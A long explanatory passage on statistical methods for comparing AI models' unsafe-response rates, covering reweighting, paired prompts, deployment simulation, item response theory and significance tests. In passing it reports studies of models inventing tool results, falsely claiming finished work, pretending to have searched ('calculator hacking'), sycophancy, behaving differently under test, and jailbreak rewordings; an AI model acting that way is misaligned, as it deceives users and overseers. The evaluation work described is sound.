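Reweighting can't correct errors in the votes. When voters compared a right and a wrong answer to a mathematics question, they chose the right one only 74% of the time.

### Observed and expected failures

Direct standardization requires each model's rate in every slice. If a developer publishes only the mix and the total number of unsafe responses, an evaluator can use indirect standardization. The evaluator takes reference rates for each slice, perhaps from an older model with plenty of test data, and calculates how many unsafe responses a model with those rates would have given on the same mix. The score is the observed number divided by this expected number, so a score above 1 is worse than the reference. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for deaths and call it a standardized mortality ratio.

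This method correctly ranks chatbot B as safer than chatbot A. The reference failure rates, taken from their combined results, are about 2.7% in English and 15.7% in Swahili. At those rates, A would have had about 40 failures, but it had 47, a ratio of 1.18. B would have had about 105, but it had 98, a ratio of 0.93.

But indirect standardization can itself reverse. Suppose the reference rates are 2% in English and 10% in Swahili, and the methods had these results on 10,000 prompts each:

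| | English | Swahili | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 198 of 9,000 (2.2%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 418 | 280 | 1.49 |
| Method B | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 1,800 of 9,000 (20%) | 1,820 | 920 | 1.98 |

A is worse in both languages but has the lower overall ratio. A fails 1.1 times as often as the reference in English and 2.2 times as often in Swahili, while B fails 1.0 times as often in English and 2.0 times as often in Swahili. Each model's overall ratio is the average of its two language ratios, weighted by each language's share of the model's expected failures. English accounts for 64% of A's expected failures but 2% of B's, so A's overall ratio is pulled toward 1.1 and B's stays close to 2.0.

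Each ratio fairly compares one model with the reference on that model's own mix, but the two ratios may not be comparable with each other. They are comparable if each model's rate differs from the reference rate by a factor that stays the same in every slice, because the weights then make no difference. Checking this requires the slice rates, and an evaluator who has those can standardize directly. With equal weights, A's rate here is 12.1% and B's is 11%.

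### Weighting individual prompts

Slices become very small when an evaluator balances several properties at once. Ten languages, 16 policy areas and three lengths make 480 slices. Propensity weighting avoids this by giving each prompt its own weight. The evaluator combines both test sets and trains a simple statistical model to predict a prompt's propensity, which is the probability that it came from A's test given its properties.

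The usual method weights each of A's prompts by 1 divided by its propensity, and each of B's by 1 divided by the probability that it came from B's test. If language is the only property, the propensity is 900 ÷ 1,300 (69%) for English prompts and 100 ÷ 700 (14%) for Swahili ones. Each of A's Swahili prompts therefore counts 7 times and each of its English prompts about 1.4 times. After weighting, both test sets have the pooled mix of 35% Swahili, so the standardized rates are again 8.95% and 6.55%.

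These weights can become very large when a type of prompt is rare in one of the sets, so Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer a different set of weights. They weight each item by the probability that an item of its type comes from the other set. A's Swahili prompts get a weight of 0.86 and its English ones 0.31, while B's get 0.14 and 0.69. Both sets then have a mix of about 24% Swahili, and the rates are 7.0% for A and 5.1% for B. No weight can exceed 1, but the target is now the mix that the two sets have most in common, which may not match any service or policy.

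Gao and colleagues used these weights to study classifiers that return a list of possible answers instead of one. They compared average list length between groups, such as men and women, both overall and within subgroups such as occupations. For one method of classifying short biographies by occupation, the overall gap and the gap within an occupation had opposite signs in 20 comparisons. Weighting reduced this to 2.

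In one year of a test that predicted income, however, the number of reversals rose from 182 to 202. The gaps involved had become tiny, so a measure that accounts for their size fell from 2.675 to 0.144. A count of reversals can therefore be misleading if most of them are between nearly equal numbers.

In that study, some of the properties used for weighting came from the classifier's own outputs, such as its confidence. This was reasonable because the same classifier served both groups. An evaluator comparing two models should use only properties of the prompts, because weighting by a model's confidence or refusals would create the same problems as defining slices by the models' responses.

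To match a target such as real traffic, an evaluator can weight each test prompt by a density ratio, which is how common that type of prompt is in the target divided by how common it is in the test. If traffic is 95% English and 5% Swahili, A's English prompts get a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.06 and its Swahili prompts get 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5. The evaluator needs to know the properties of each request in the traffic, such as its language, but doesn't need safe or unsafe labels.

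### The cost of large weights

With equal weights for the two languages, one unsafe response in Swahili adds half a percentage point to A's standardized rate, because A received only 100 Swahili prompts and they carry half the total weight. One unsafe response in English adds less than 0.06 points. A few chance results in Swahili can therefore change A's standardized rate a lot.

A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which Gao and colleagues also report. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Each chatbot answered 1,000 prompts, but after weighting they are worth fewer:

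| Target mix | Swahili share | Effective size of A's test | Effective size of B's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly English | 5% | 973 | 442 |
| Mix in common (Gao and colleagues' weights) | 24% | 829 | 645 |
| Pooled | 35% | 590 | 793 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 360 | 960 |

A test loses the least precision when the target mix is close to its own. The formula assumes that results vary equally in every slice, but here they vary much more in Swahili, so the real loss is larger than the formula gives. With equal weights, the standard error of A's rate (its typical chance error) triples from about 0.65 points to 2.0.

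Many analysts cap the largest weights to limit this, but capping brings back some of the original difference in mix. In the equal-weights case, A's Swahili prompts have a weight of 5. If an evaluator caps all weights at 2, Swahili makes up only about 29% of A's weighted test but still half of B's. A's rate then falls to 7.9%, B's stays at 8.5%, and the reversal returns. Checking the mixes again after capping shows how much of the difference has come back.

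### Missing slices

Reweighting can't help if one model was never tested on a slice. If A had answered no Swahili prompts, its Swahili rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. With equal weights, A's standardized rate would then be between 1.5% and 51.5%. B's is 8.5%, so A could be safer or less safe than B.

Limits like these are sometimes enough to show which model is safer. If 95% of traffic is English, A's unsafe rate is at least 0.95 × 3% = 2.85%, even if A never fails in Swahili. B's rate is 2.65%, so B is safer on this mix if the measured rates are accurate.

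Gringras's results include a real example of a missing slice. Gemini 3 Pro has a combined safety score of 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini's score covers only three benchmarks. Gringras discarded its sycophancy results after finding that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. Sycophancy was the hardest benchmark by far, and Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer only 49.0% of the time. Without that benchmark, Opus would score about 94%, ahead of Gemini.

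The simplest solution is to drop the slice for both models, but then the comparison no longer covers sycophancy. Another is to calculate the sycophancy score Gemini would have needed to match Opus over all four benchmarks. It would have had to resist sycophancy on roughly two thirds of the questions, and none of the five models with valid results reached half. Gemini might still have reached two thirds, and Gringras warns that building the test software mainly with Opus could have given Opus an advantage. But the published scores give no good reason to rank Gemini first.

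Propensity weights can hide a missing slice because the calculation runs normally without it. If A had no Swahili prompts, the usual weights would still count B's, so the two weighted mixes would differ. Gao and colleagues' weights would be zero for B's Swahili prompts, which would drop Swahili from the comparison. Comparing each test's weighted mix with the intended one reveals either problem.

### Prompts that differ within a slice

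All of these methods assume that prompts in the same slice are alike across the two tests. Suppose A's 100 Swahili prompts were all jailbreaks, but only half of B's 600 were. B might have failed on 25% of the jailbreaks and 5% of the plain requests, for an overall Swahili failure rate of 15%. A's 20% would then be better than B's 25% on jailbreaks, but standardizing by language would still count B as safer in Swahili because its prompts were easier.

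Results can vary widely within a slice. GPT-4o scored very differently on OpenAI's old and new tests of non-violent illicit requests, but an evaluator who standardized by harm category would treat both scores as estimates of the same rate.

The format of a question can also change which model ranks first. Gringras put 70 sycophancy questions to five models, both as multiple choice and as open-ended questions. Opus gave 42.1% non-sycophantic answers in multiple choice and 75.0% in the open-ended format, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%. GPT-5.2 therefore came first in multiple choice and Opus in the open-ended format. A language model judged the open-ended answers and a simple program scored the multiple-choice ones, so the scoring may explain some of the change.

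In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) state two assumptions behind density-ratio weights. The labeled data must include every type of case found in the target data, and within each type, the other properties and the outcomes must have the same distribution in both datasets. They show what happens when the second assumption fails, using a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In each test, they reweighted old data to estimate the model's F1 score on new data.

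When customers really had become less active, reweighting had an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. In a second test, the researchers set the activity records of half the customers to zero, as a software fault might. Reweighting then made the estimate worse, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.09, because it treated active customers with missing records as inactive, and inactive customers cancel more often.

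Something similar could happen in a safety test if the label "Swahili" covered machine-translated prompts in one set and real users' messages in the other. Labeling errors can also put prompts in the wrong slice. In a validation test, BenchHub's automatic labels gave the correct subject for 87.1% of questions. An evaluator can divide the slices further, by format or by whether a prompt is a jailbreak, but only by differences that someone has noticed and recorded.

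## Running both models on the same prompts

Evaluators can give two AI models exactly the same prompts. Medical researchers have to compare different patients, or the same patients at different times, because a patient who takes a drug can't go back and have the same illness without it. If chatbots A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts, each prompt-defined slice makes up the same share of both tests, including slices that nobody recorded, so the results need no reweighting and a full reversal can't happen. Sharing prompts also removes hidden differences between the two models' prompts within a slice, which standardizing can't correct.

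Designers of safety benchmarks normally give every model the same prompts, according to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). The mix of prompts differs mainly when someone compares scores from different tests, reports or periods.

### The paired comparison step by step

The evaluator starts with prompts that don't come from either model's past failures, since such prompts would put that model at a disadvantage. Both models then answer every prompt with the same standing instructions, tools, length limit and number of attempts. One judge labels all the responses by the same criteria, ideally without knowing which model wrote them.

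Next, the evaluator compares the labels prompt by prompt. Suppose A responds unsafely to 115 of 1,000 prompts and B to 85, including 60 prompts where both do. A alone responds unsafely to 55 prompts and B alone to 25, so A's unsafe rate is 3 percentage points higher (30 ÷ 1,000). Only the 80 prompts on which the labels differ affect the gap, and reading the responses to them shows how the models differ.

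Pairing also reduces chance error, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing for this reason. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the method to more than two models.

Some responses can't be scored, for example because the software crashed. If the evaluator drops a prompt for one model, it has to go for the other as well. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are half English and half Swahili, and a fault loses A's responses to 340 typical Swahili prompts:

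| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| No responses lost | 115 of 1,000 (11.5%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |
| 340 prompts dropped for A only | 47 of 660 (7.1%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |
| 340 prompts dropped for both | 47 of 660 (7.1%) | 34 of 660 (5.2%) |

Dropping the prompts only for A brings the reversal back, because it leaves A with a much smaller share of Swahili.

Keeping only the prompts answered in both conditions changes the result little when few answers are missing. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 5.7, 9.1, 2.5 and 1.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. When they kept only prompts with an answer in both conditions, the increases were 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points.

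Another model in the same study, VibeThinker-3B, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of 1,200 harmful prompts. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, but a missing answer isn't a refusal. If every missing answer were unsafe, the rate would be about 48%. Dropping the unanswered prompts can also bias the comparison, since a model may fail to finish on unusual ones. The paired result then holds only for prompts that both models answered, so a report should give the number dropped.

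### Replaying real conversations

Comparing two models on the same test prompts may still be a poor guide to how they compare in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in agent safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. If one model misreads tests more often than the other, the comparison could rank them wrongly for real use.

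*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which takes its prompts from real conversations instead. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which they call the prefix. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader model checks the replies for each type of bad behavior, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will behave that way after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

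The simulated conversations look realistic to a model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all the traditional tests.

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from those models and GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data. The data excluded business customers, the coding agent Codex and chats with attached files. The grader looked for 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine included inventing tool results. The team finalized its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although it had improved the method after the model's release. It made the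 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

As a baseline, the researchers used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. These cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 chances to predict whether a behavior would become more or less common:

| Correct predictions of direction | Deployment Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
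|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller change | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

OpenAI highlights the top row, which covers the largest and most important changes. But no one knows before release which rates will change that much, and for smaller changes neither method did much better than a coin toss. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses in the top row concern extremist content. All the models scored 0% on those prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremist content, Deployment Simulation gets 9 of 10 right and Challenging Prompts gets 7. Deployment Simulation still looks better, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest.

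The method also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

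Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on the behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was closer for 8 of 11.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so developers still need targeted tests for rare but severe failures.

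### Traffic that changes between releases

The prefixes come from conversations with the old model, and people may use the new one differently. To measure this effect, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and on conversations from GPT-5.2's release. Both runs used the same model and simulation software, so any difference in results came from the conversations. They then compared the run on GPT-5.4's own conversations with its real behavior to measure the error caused by the simulation itself.

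Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

A factor of 2.5 is still large compared with many differences between models. For example, the real rate of hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a factor of 2.2. A change in traffic could hide a difference of that size, or create a false one, if someone compared each model's rate in its own conversations. Running both models on the same prefixes prevents this and also cancels any simulation error that affects both models equally.

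Traffic changes within a release too. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during this time, so traffic may not explain all of the variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available. They also warn that the results may not apply to a model with major new abilities, because people may ask it for things that don't appear in the old conversations.

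### A public substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers can't use private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could take their place. WildChat is a public set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each, and compared the rates of 19 behaviors in the rewritten replies with the rates in ChatGPT.

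About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, for behaviors ranging from very rare to fairly common. For the three models that Williams and colleagues studied, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts are useful for spotting large problems but are weak evidence for choosing between two similar models.

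The forecasts were much worse for six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Researchers can use public prompts to compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding serious misbehavior, the two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may partly reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

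They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Where pairing breaks down

Once a developer withdraws a model, no one else can run it unless its weights are public. If its old prompts and responses survive, an evaluator can run the new model on the same prompts and have one judge label both sets of responses. A model that is still available can also change without notice. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 500 prompts to 16 online model services and matched the new responses to earlier ones, correctly identifying 13 of the 14 distinct models. A similar check could help an evaluator notice that a familiar name now refers to a different model.

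Private test sets, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, are another obstacle. The owner can often run competitors' models on them, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison or check whether the prompts favor the owner's model.

Conversations are harder to pair because they diverge after the first reply. Deployment Simulation avoids this by scoring only one new reply, but the new model has to continue a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, which may differ from what the new model would have written. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns, but this didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. To compare whole conversations, an evaluator can give both models the same opening scenario and simulated user, then count a conversation as unsafe if any of the model's replies is unsafe. The later messages will differ, but each scenario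 counts equally for both models, and a model that calms the user gets credit for it.

Human testers and automated attackers also choose their prompts based on how each model responds. Testing B with the attacks that worked on A would give B an advantage. It is fairer to give the same attacker the same goals and number of attempts against both models, and compare how often the attacker succeeds.

Another option is to test both models on a fixed list of attacks. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles and tried them all on 17 model configurations. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests but 91.5% of those in the style that worked best against it. VibeThinker-3B's highest compliance rate for any style was 58.8%. These maximum rates can be compared even if different styles worked best, because both models received the same 20.

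Running both models on the same prompts is harder when they use live tools, because websites change between runs and one agent may alter files that the next one needs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. The imitator could see the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services. A second model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. When the imitator had this extra information, the share of simulated runs that the second model mistook for the real one rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

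The simulation may be less realistic for the new model, because the original run is less helpful when the new model takes a different path from the old one. OpenAI has kept using the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced roughly half as many warnings of severe misbehavior for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Anchor prompts and item response theory

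If two models answered different tests that share some prompts, the shared prompts, called anchors, can link the tests. Suppose model A responds safely to 90% of the anchors and model B to 95%. A's odds of a safe response are 9 to 1 and B's are 19 to 1, about 2.1 times as high. Suppose A also responds safely to 70% of a harder set that B didn't answer, which is odds of 7 to 3. If B's odds were 2.1 times as high on that set too, B would respond safely to about 83% of it.

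Item response theory does this for many models and prompts at once. Exam designers use it to compare students who took different versions of a test. In its simplest form, each model has a safety level θ and each prompt has a difficulty β:

P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model has a 50% chance of responding safely when its safety level, θ, equals the prompt's difficulty. Each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of a safe response by about 2.7. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from Chatbot Arena, with a prompt in place of the opposing model. Safety levels and difficulties are estimated together, so a model tested on hard prompts gets credit for their difficulty. The tests must share some prompts, or other models must have answered prompts from both. Otherwise, a high score could mean either a safer model or an easier test.

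Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a longer version to study safety across languages:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The new terms are the model's own strength or weakness in a language (δ), the language's overall difficulty (γ), and the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language (τ). All three are zero in English, so θ is the model's safety in English.

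Each of the 61 model configurations answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 labeled each response safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300, its labels matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

The study used as anchors 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages. Every configuration answered the same prompts, so the anchors link languages rather than models. The study therefore shows how the method handles safety data, but doesn't test it on two models that answered different prompts.

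The τ values helped find faulty translations. The Bengali translation turned a request to "hot-wire" a car into a question about warming one up, and its τ was among the highest in the study. Ranking the configurations by θ instead of by overall unsafe rate moved 43% of them by at least 10 places. Some movement is expected, because θ refers to English and the overall rate covers all ten languages. Within a single language, rankings by estimated safety and by unsafe rate agreed closely.

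The method assumes that a single safety level explains most of the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues found good support for this in their main dataset, where the strongest common factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. In a second dataset it was 3.3 times as large, just above the study's cutoff of 3. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found less support in eight safety benchmarks that also covered truthfulness and unnecessary refusals. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused, so anchors that test refusals can't link two tests of truthfulness.

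The anchors also have to be equally hard for both models, apart from the difference in their safety levels. If A's developer had trained it on the anchors, A would look safer on every other prompt as well. Bad anchors can be hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which half the prompts became harder in other languages, and 60% of the anchors their method chose were altered prompts, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. With a more realistic mix of changes, the figure was 27%.

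Estimating prompt difficulty takes many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192, and still had to adjust the standard method because it exaggerated how well some prompts separated models. With the resulting estimates, they could use short tests to rank new models by refusal strictness. For models left out of the estimation, rankings from 25 chosen prompts had a correlation of 0.94 with rankings from the full benchmarks, compared with 0.90 for 25 random prompts. A developer could therefore run each model on a few dozen fixed prompts before retiring it, and later evaluators could use the results to link old tests to new ones.

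## Sampling error and judge error within slices

Splitting a test into slices leaves less data for each comparison. Only 20 of chatbot A's Swahili responses were unsafe, so a few different responses, or a few mistakes by the judge, could change which chatbot looks safer in Swahili.

### Is the reversal more than noise?

The standard error of a gap is the typical size of its chance error. When two models answer separate prompts, with unsafe rates p on n prompts and q on m prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m). Researchers usually call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time if the models were equally safe.

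| Comparison | Safer in the test | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | A | 5.1 points | 1.15 | 4.4 |
| English | B | 1.0 point | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Swahili | B | 5.0 points | 4.26 | 1.2 |
| Standardized to the pooled mix | B | 2.4 points | 1.60 | 1.5 |

Only the overall gap is significant, and it is misleading because it comes from the difference in language mix. A larger test with the same proportions would make it even more significant. The gaps in B's favor within each language could easily be due to chance, so these counts don't establish a reversal. If the methods were equally safe in each language, A would still almost certainly lead overall, and B would lead in both languages about a quarter of the time.

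The 95% interval for the standardized gap runs from 5.5 points in B's favor to 0.7 points in A's. Someone choosing between the methods can therefore dismiss A's 5.1-point lead, but can't conclude that B is better.

Even a textbook reversal can fail a test of this kind. *Optimal exact tests for composite alternative hypotheses on cross tabulated data* (Yekutieli, 2013) examined 326 defendants in Florida murder trials. Courts sentenced 11.9% of the white defendants and 10.2% of the Black defendants to death. But the rate was higher for Black defendants both in cases with white victims (17.5% against 12.6%) and in cases with Black victims (5.8% against 0%). Only nine white defendants had Black victims.

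Yekutieli listed the 217 possible tables with the same totals as the real one for each group of victims, and ranked them by how strongly they supported a reversal. The p-value is the chance of getting a table at least as supportive as the real one if the defendant's race made no difference within either group. It was 0.15 under one ranking and 0.14 under another, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a smaller p-value would have been evidence of a difference in at least one group, not necessarily in both.

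### Every slice has to pass

The claim that B is safer in both languages is wrong if it fails in either one. Statisticians handle such claims with an intersection-union test, which accepts the claim only if every slice shows a significant result in the claimed direction. The p-value for the whole claim is the largest of the slice p-values. The slice p-values here are 0.27 for English and 0.24 for Swahili, so the p-value for the whole claim is 0.27. A claim of a full reversal also needs a significant overall gap in the opposite direction, which this example has.

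Running several tests normally calls for a stricter threshold. According to the US drug regulator's guidance, the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), if success on any one measure counts as success, a useless drug has about a 5% chance of passing with two independent measures, 7% with three and 22% with ten, instead of the intended 2.5%. A stricter threshold is also needed to claim that a new model is worse in at least one language, but not to claim that it is worse in every language, because each added language is another test the claim must pass. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) makes this point, citing a 1982 proof by the statistician Roger Berger.

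Requiring every slice to pass lowers power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) explains that designers of such tests have to adjust for power but can leave the significance threshold unchanged. If each slice has 80% power and the slices are independent, the chance that all of them pass is 64% with two slices, 33% with five and 11% with ten. If the true rates in the example were exactly those in the table, power would be only about 20% in English and 22% in Swahili, and a repeat of the test would find significant gaps in both languages only about 4% of the time.

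For 80% power in one slice, each model needs about 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)² prompts there:

| Prompts per model | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| In the example (A, B) | 900, 400 | 100, 600 |
| For 80% power in each language | 3,820 | 900 |
| For an 80% chance that both pass | 5,020 | 1,190 |

English needs more prompts because the gap there is so small, although it looks like the better-tested language.

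Loosening the threshold to recover power would make a false claim more likely if B is much safer in Swahili but no safer in English. The Swahili test would nearly always pass, so the English test would be the only protection against that claim. Some statisticians would loosen the threshold because, if the methods were equally safe in both languages, B would pass both tests by luck only about once in 1,600 tries (0.025²). *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes the rule as conservative for this reason.

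### What pairing gains

Running both models on the same prompts reduces the sample sizes needed. In the earlier paired example, A gave unsafe responses to 115 of 1,000 prompts and B to 85. Their labels differed on 80 prompts, with only A unsafe on 55 and only B unsafe on 25. The 3-point gap is 3.4 standard errors with shared prompts, but would be 2.2 if each model had been given separate prompts. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, uses only the 80 prompts with different labels and checks whether a 55-to-25 split is too uneven to be plausible from 80 fair coin tosses.

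*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined paired and unpaired tests on 40 comparisons between small open-weight models. For a typical comparison, an unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so the difference could be larger or smaller for safety prompts. A correlation of 0.5 between the two chatbots' labels would roughly halve the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing both tests, to about 2,560 in English and 600 in Swahili.

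Many close rankings remain uncertain even with pairing. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the benchmark had too few questions for 80% power to detect a gap of the size observed. These included all seven gaps of 2 points or less and none above 5 points. Kotawala also warns that, when planning sample sizes, applying the usual correction for pairing to the size per group from the calculators G\*Power or R's pwr gives about half the number of prompts needed.

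An exact test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, is safer in small slices. Five differing labels that all favor the same model give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031, so a result needs at least six to be significant. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to tests of AI agents with 60 tasks. Six tasks are 10% of 60, so no smaller gap can be significant. A change that truly improved 5% of tasks would produce a significant result only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks. In a slice of 25 prompts, the smallest gap that can be significant is 24 points.

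### Slices that disagree

Masking calls for a different test, because the claim is that one model is safer in some slices and less safe in others. Medical statisticians call this a qualitative interaction, and Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the most widely used test for it in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that no two slices have gaps in opposite directions. The evaluator divides each gap by its standard error, squares the result, and adds the squares separately for the slices that favor each model. The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, which is large only if there is strong evidence in both directions. SAS's software manual *The FREQ Procedure* describes a version that uses differences between rates, which suits unsafe rates by slice.

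In the masking example, the new training method was 2 points safer in English and 8 points less safe in Swahili. If we ignore that both methods answered the same prompts, these gaps are 2.49 and 1.64 standard errors. The square of the smaller one is 2.69, just below the 5% threshold of 2.71 for two slices, so the evidence for opposite effects is not significant. Accounting for the shared prompts could easily change that. For example, if 10 Swahili prompts drew an unsafe response only from the new method and 2 only from the old one, the standard error in Swahili would fall from 4.9 points to 3.4, and the evidence would be significant.

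Gail and Simon's statistic is zero for the two chatbots because B did better in both languages, but this doesn't prove that B is safer in both. Their test assumes that the same model is safer in every slice, and a small sample will rarely provide enough evidence to reject that assumption even when it is wrong. Claiming that B is safer in both languages requires the intersection-union test.

The choice of test can also matter. On an example from Gail and Simon's article, their test gives a p-value of 0.0877, but a later method gives 0.0403, according to *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023). An evaluator should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

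Gail and Simon assumed that the estimates for different slices were independent. This assumption fails when the language slices are translations of the same prompts, because a request that is hard for one model in Hindi may also be hard for it in Bengali. *Testing Sign Agreement* (Kim, 2026) develops tests that allow for such correlations with any number of slices. It also shows that an earlier method, which repeatedly resamples the data, can give false alarms too often even in very large samples.

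### Small cells and rates near zero

Gaikwad's test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 50 standard and 25 contextual requests in each language. Here are the unsafe rates for three of the six languages, with 95% intervals:

| | English | Swahili | Tagalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 0% (0–7.1%) | 4% (1.1–13.5%) | 4% (1.1–13.5%) |
| Contextual requests | 0% (0–13.3%) | 24% (11.5–43.4%) | 12% (4.2–30.0%) |

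The usual standard error is misleading for the English results because it is zero when there are no unsafe responses, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 0%. Gaikwad used Wilson intervals, an approximation that works much better for rates near zero. An exact interval for 0 unsafe responses in 50 also has an upper limit of 7.1%, because a model with that true rate would give no unsafe responses to 50 prompts about 2.5% of the time. For 0 in 25, the upper limit is 13.7%.

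The counts can support some claims, although Gaikwad warns that "no single percentage should carry weight". Each language had the same 75 requests, so the responses can be paired with the English ones. Swahili had 8 unsafe responses and English had none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.008. This is still significant after correcting for five languages by multiplying by five, so the model was less safe in at least one language than in English. The evidence that it was less safe in all five is weaker. Tagalog had only 5 unsafe responses, for a p-value of 0.0625, so the intersection-union test, which requires a significant result in every language, does not support that claim.

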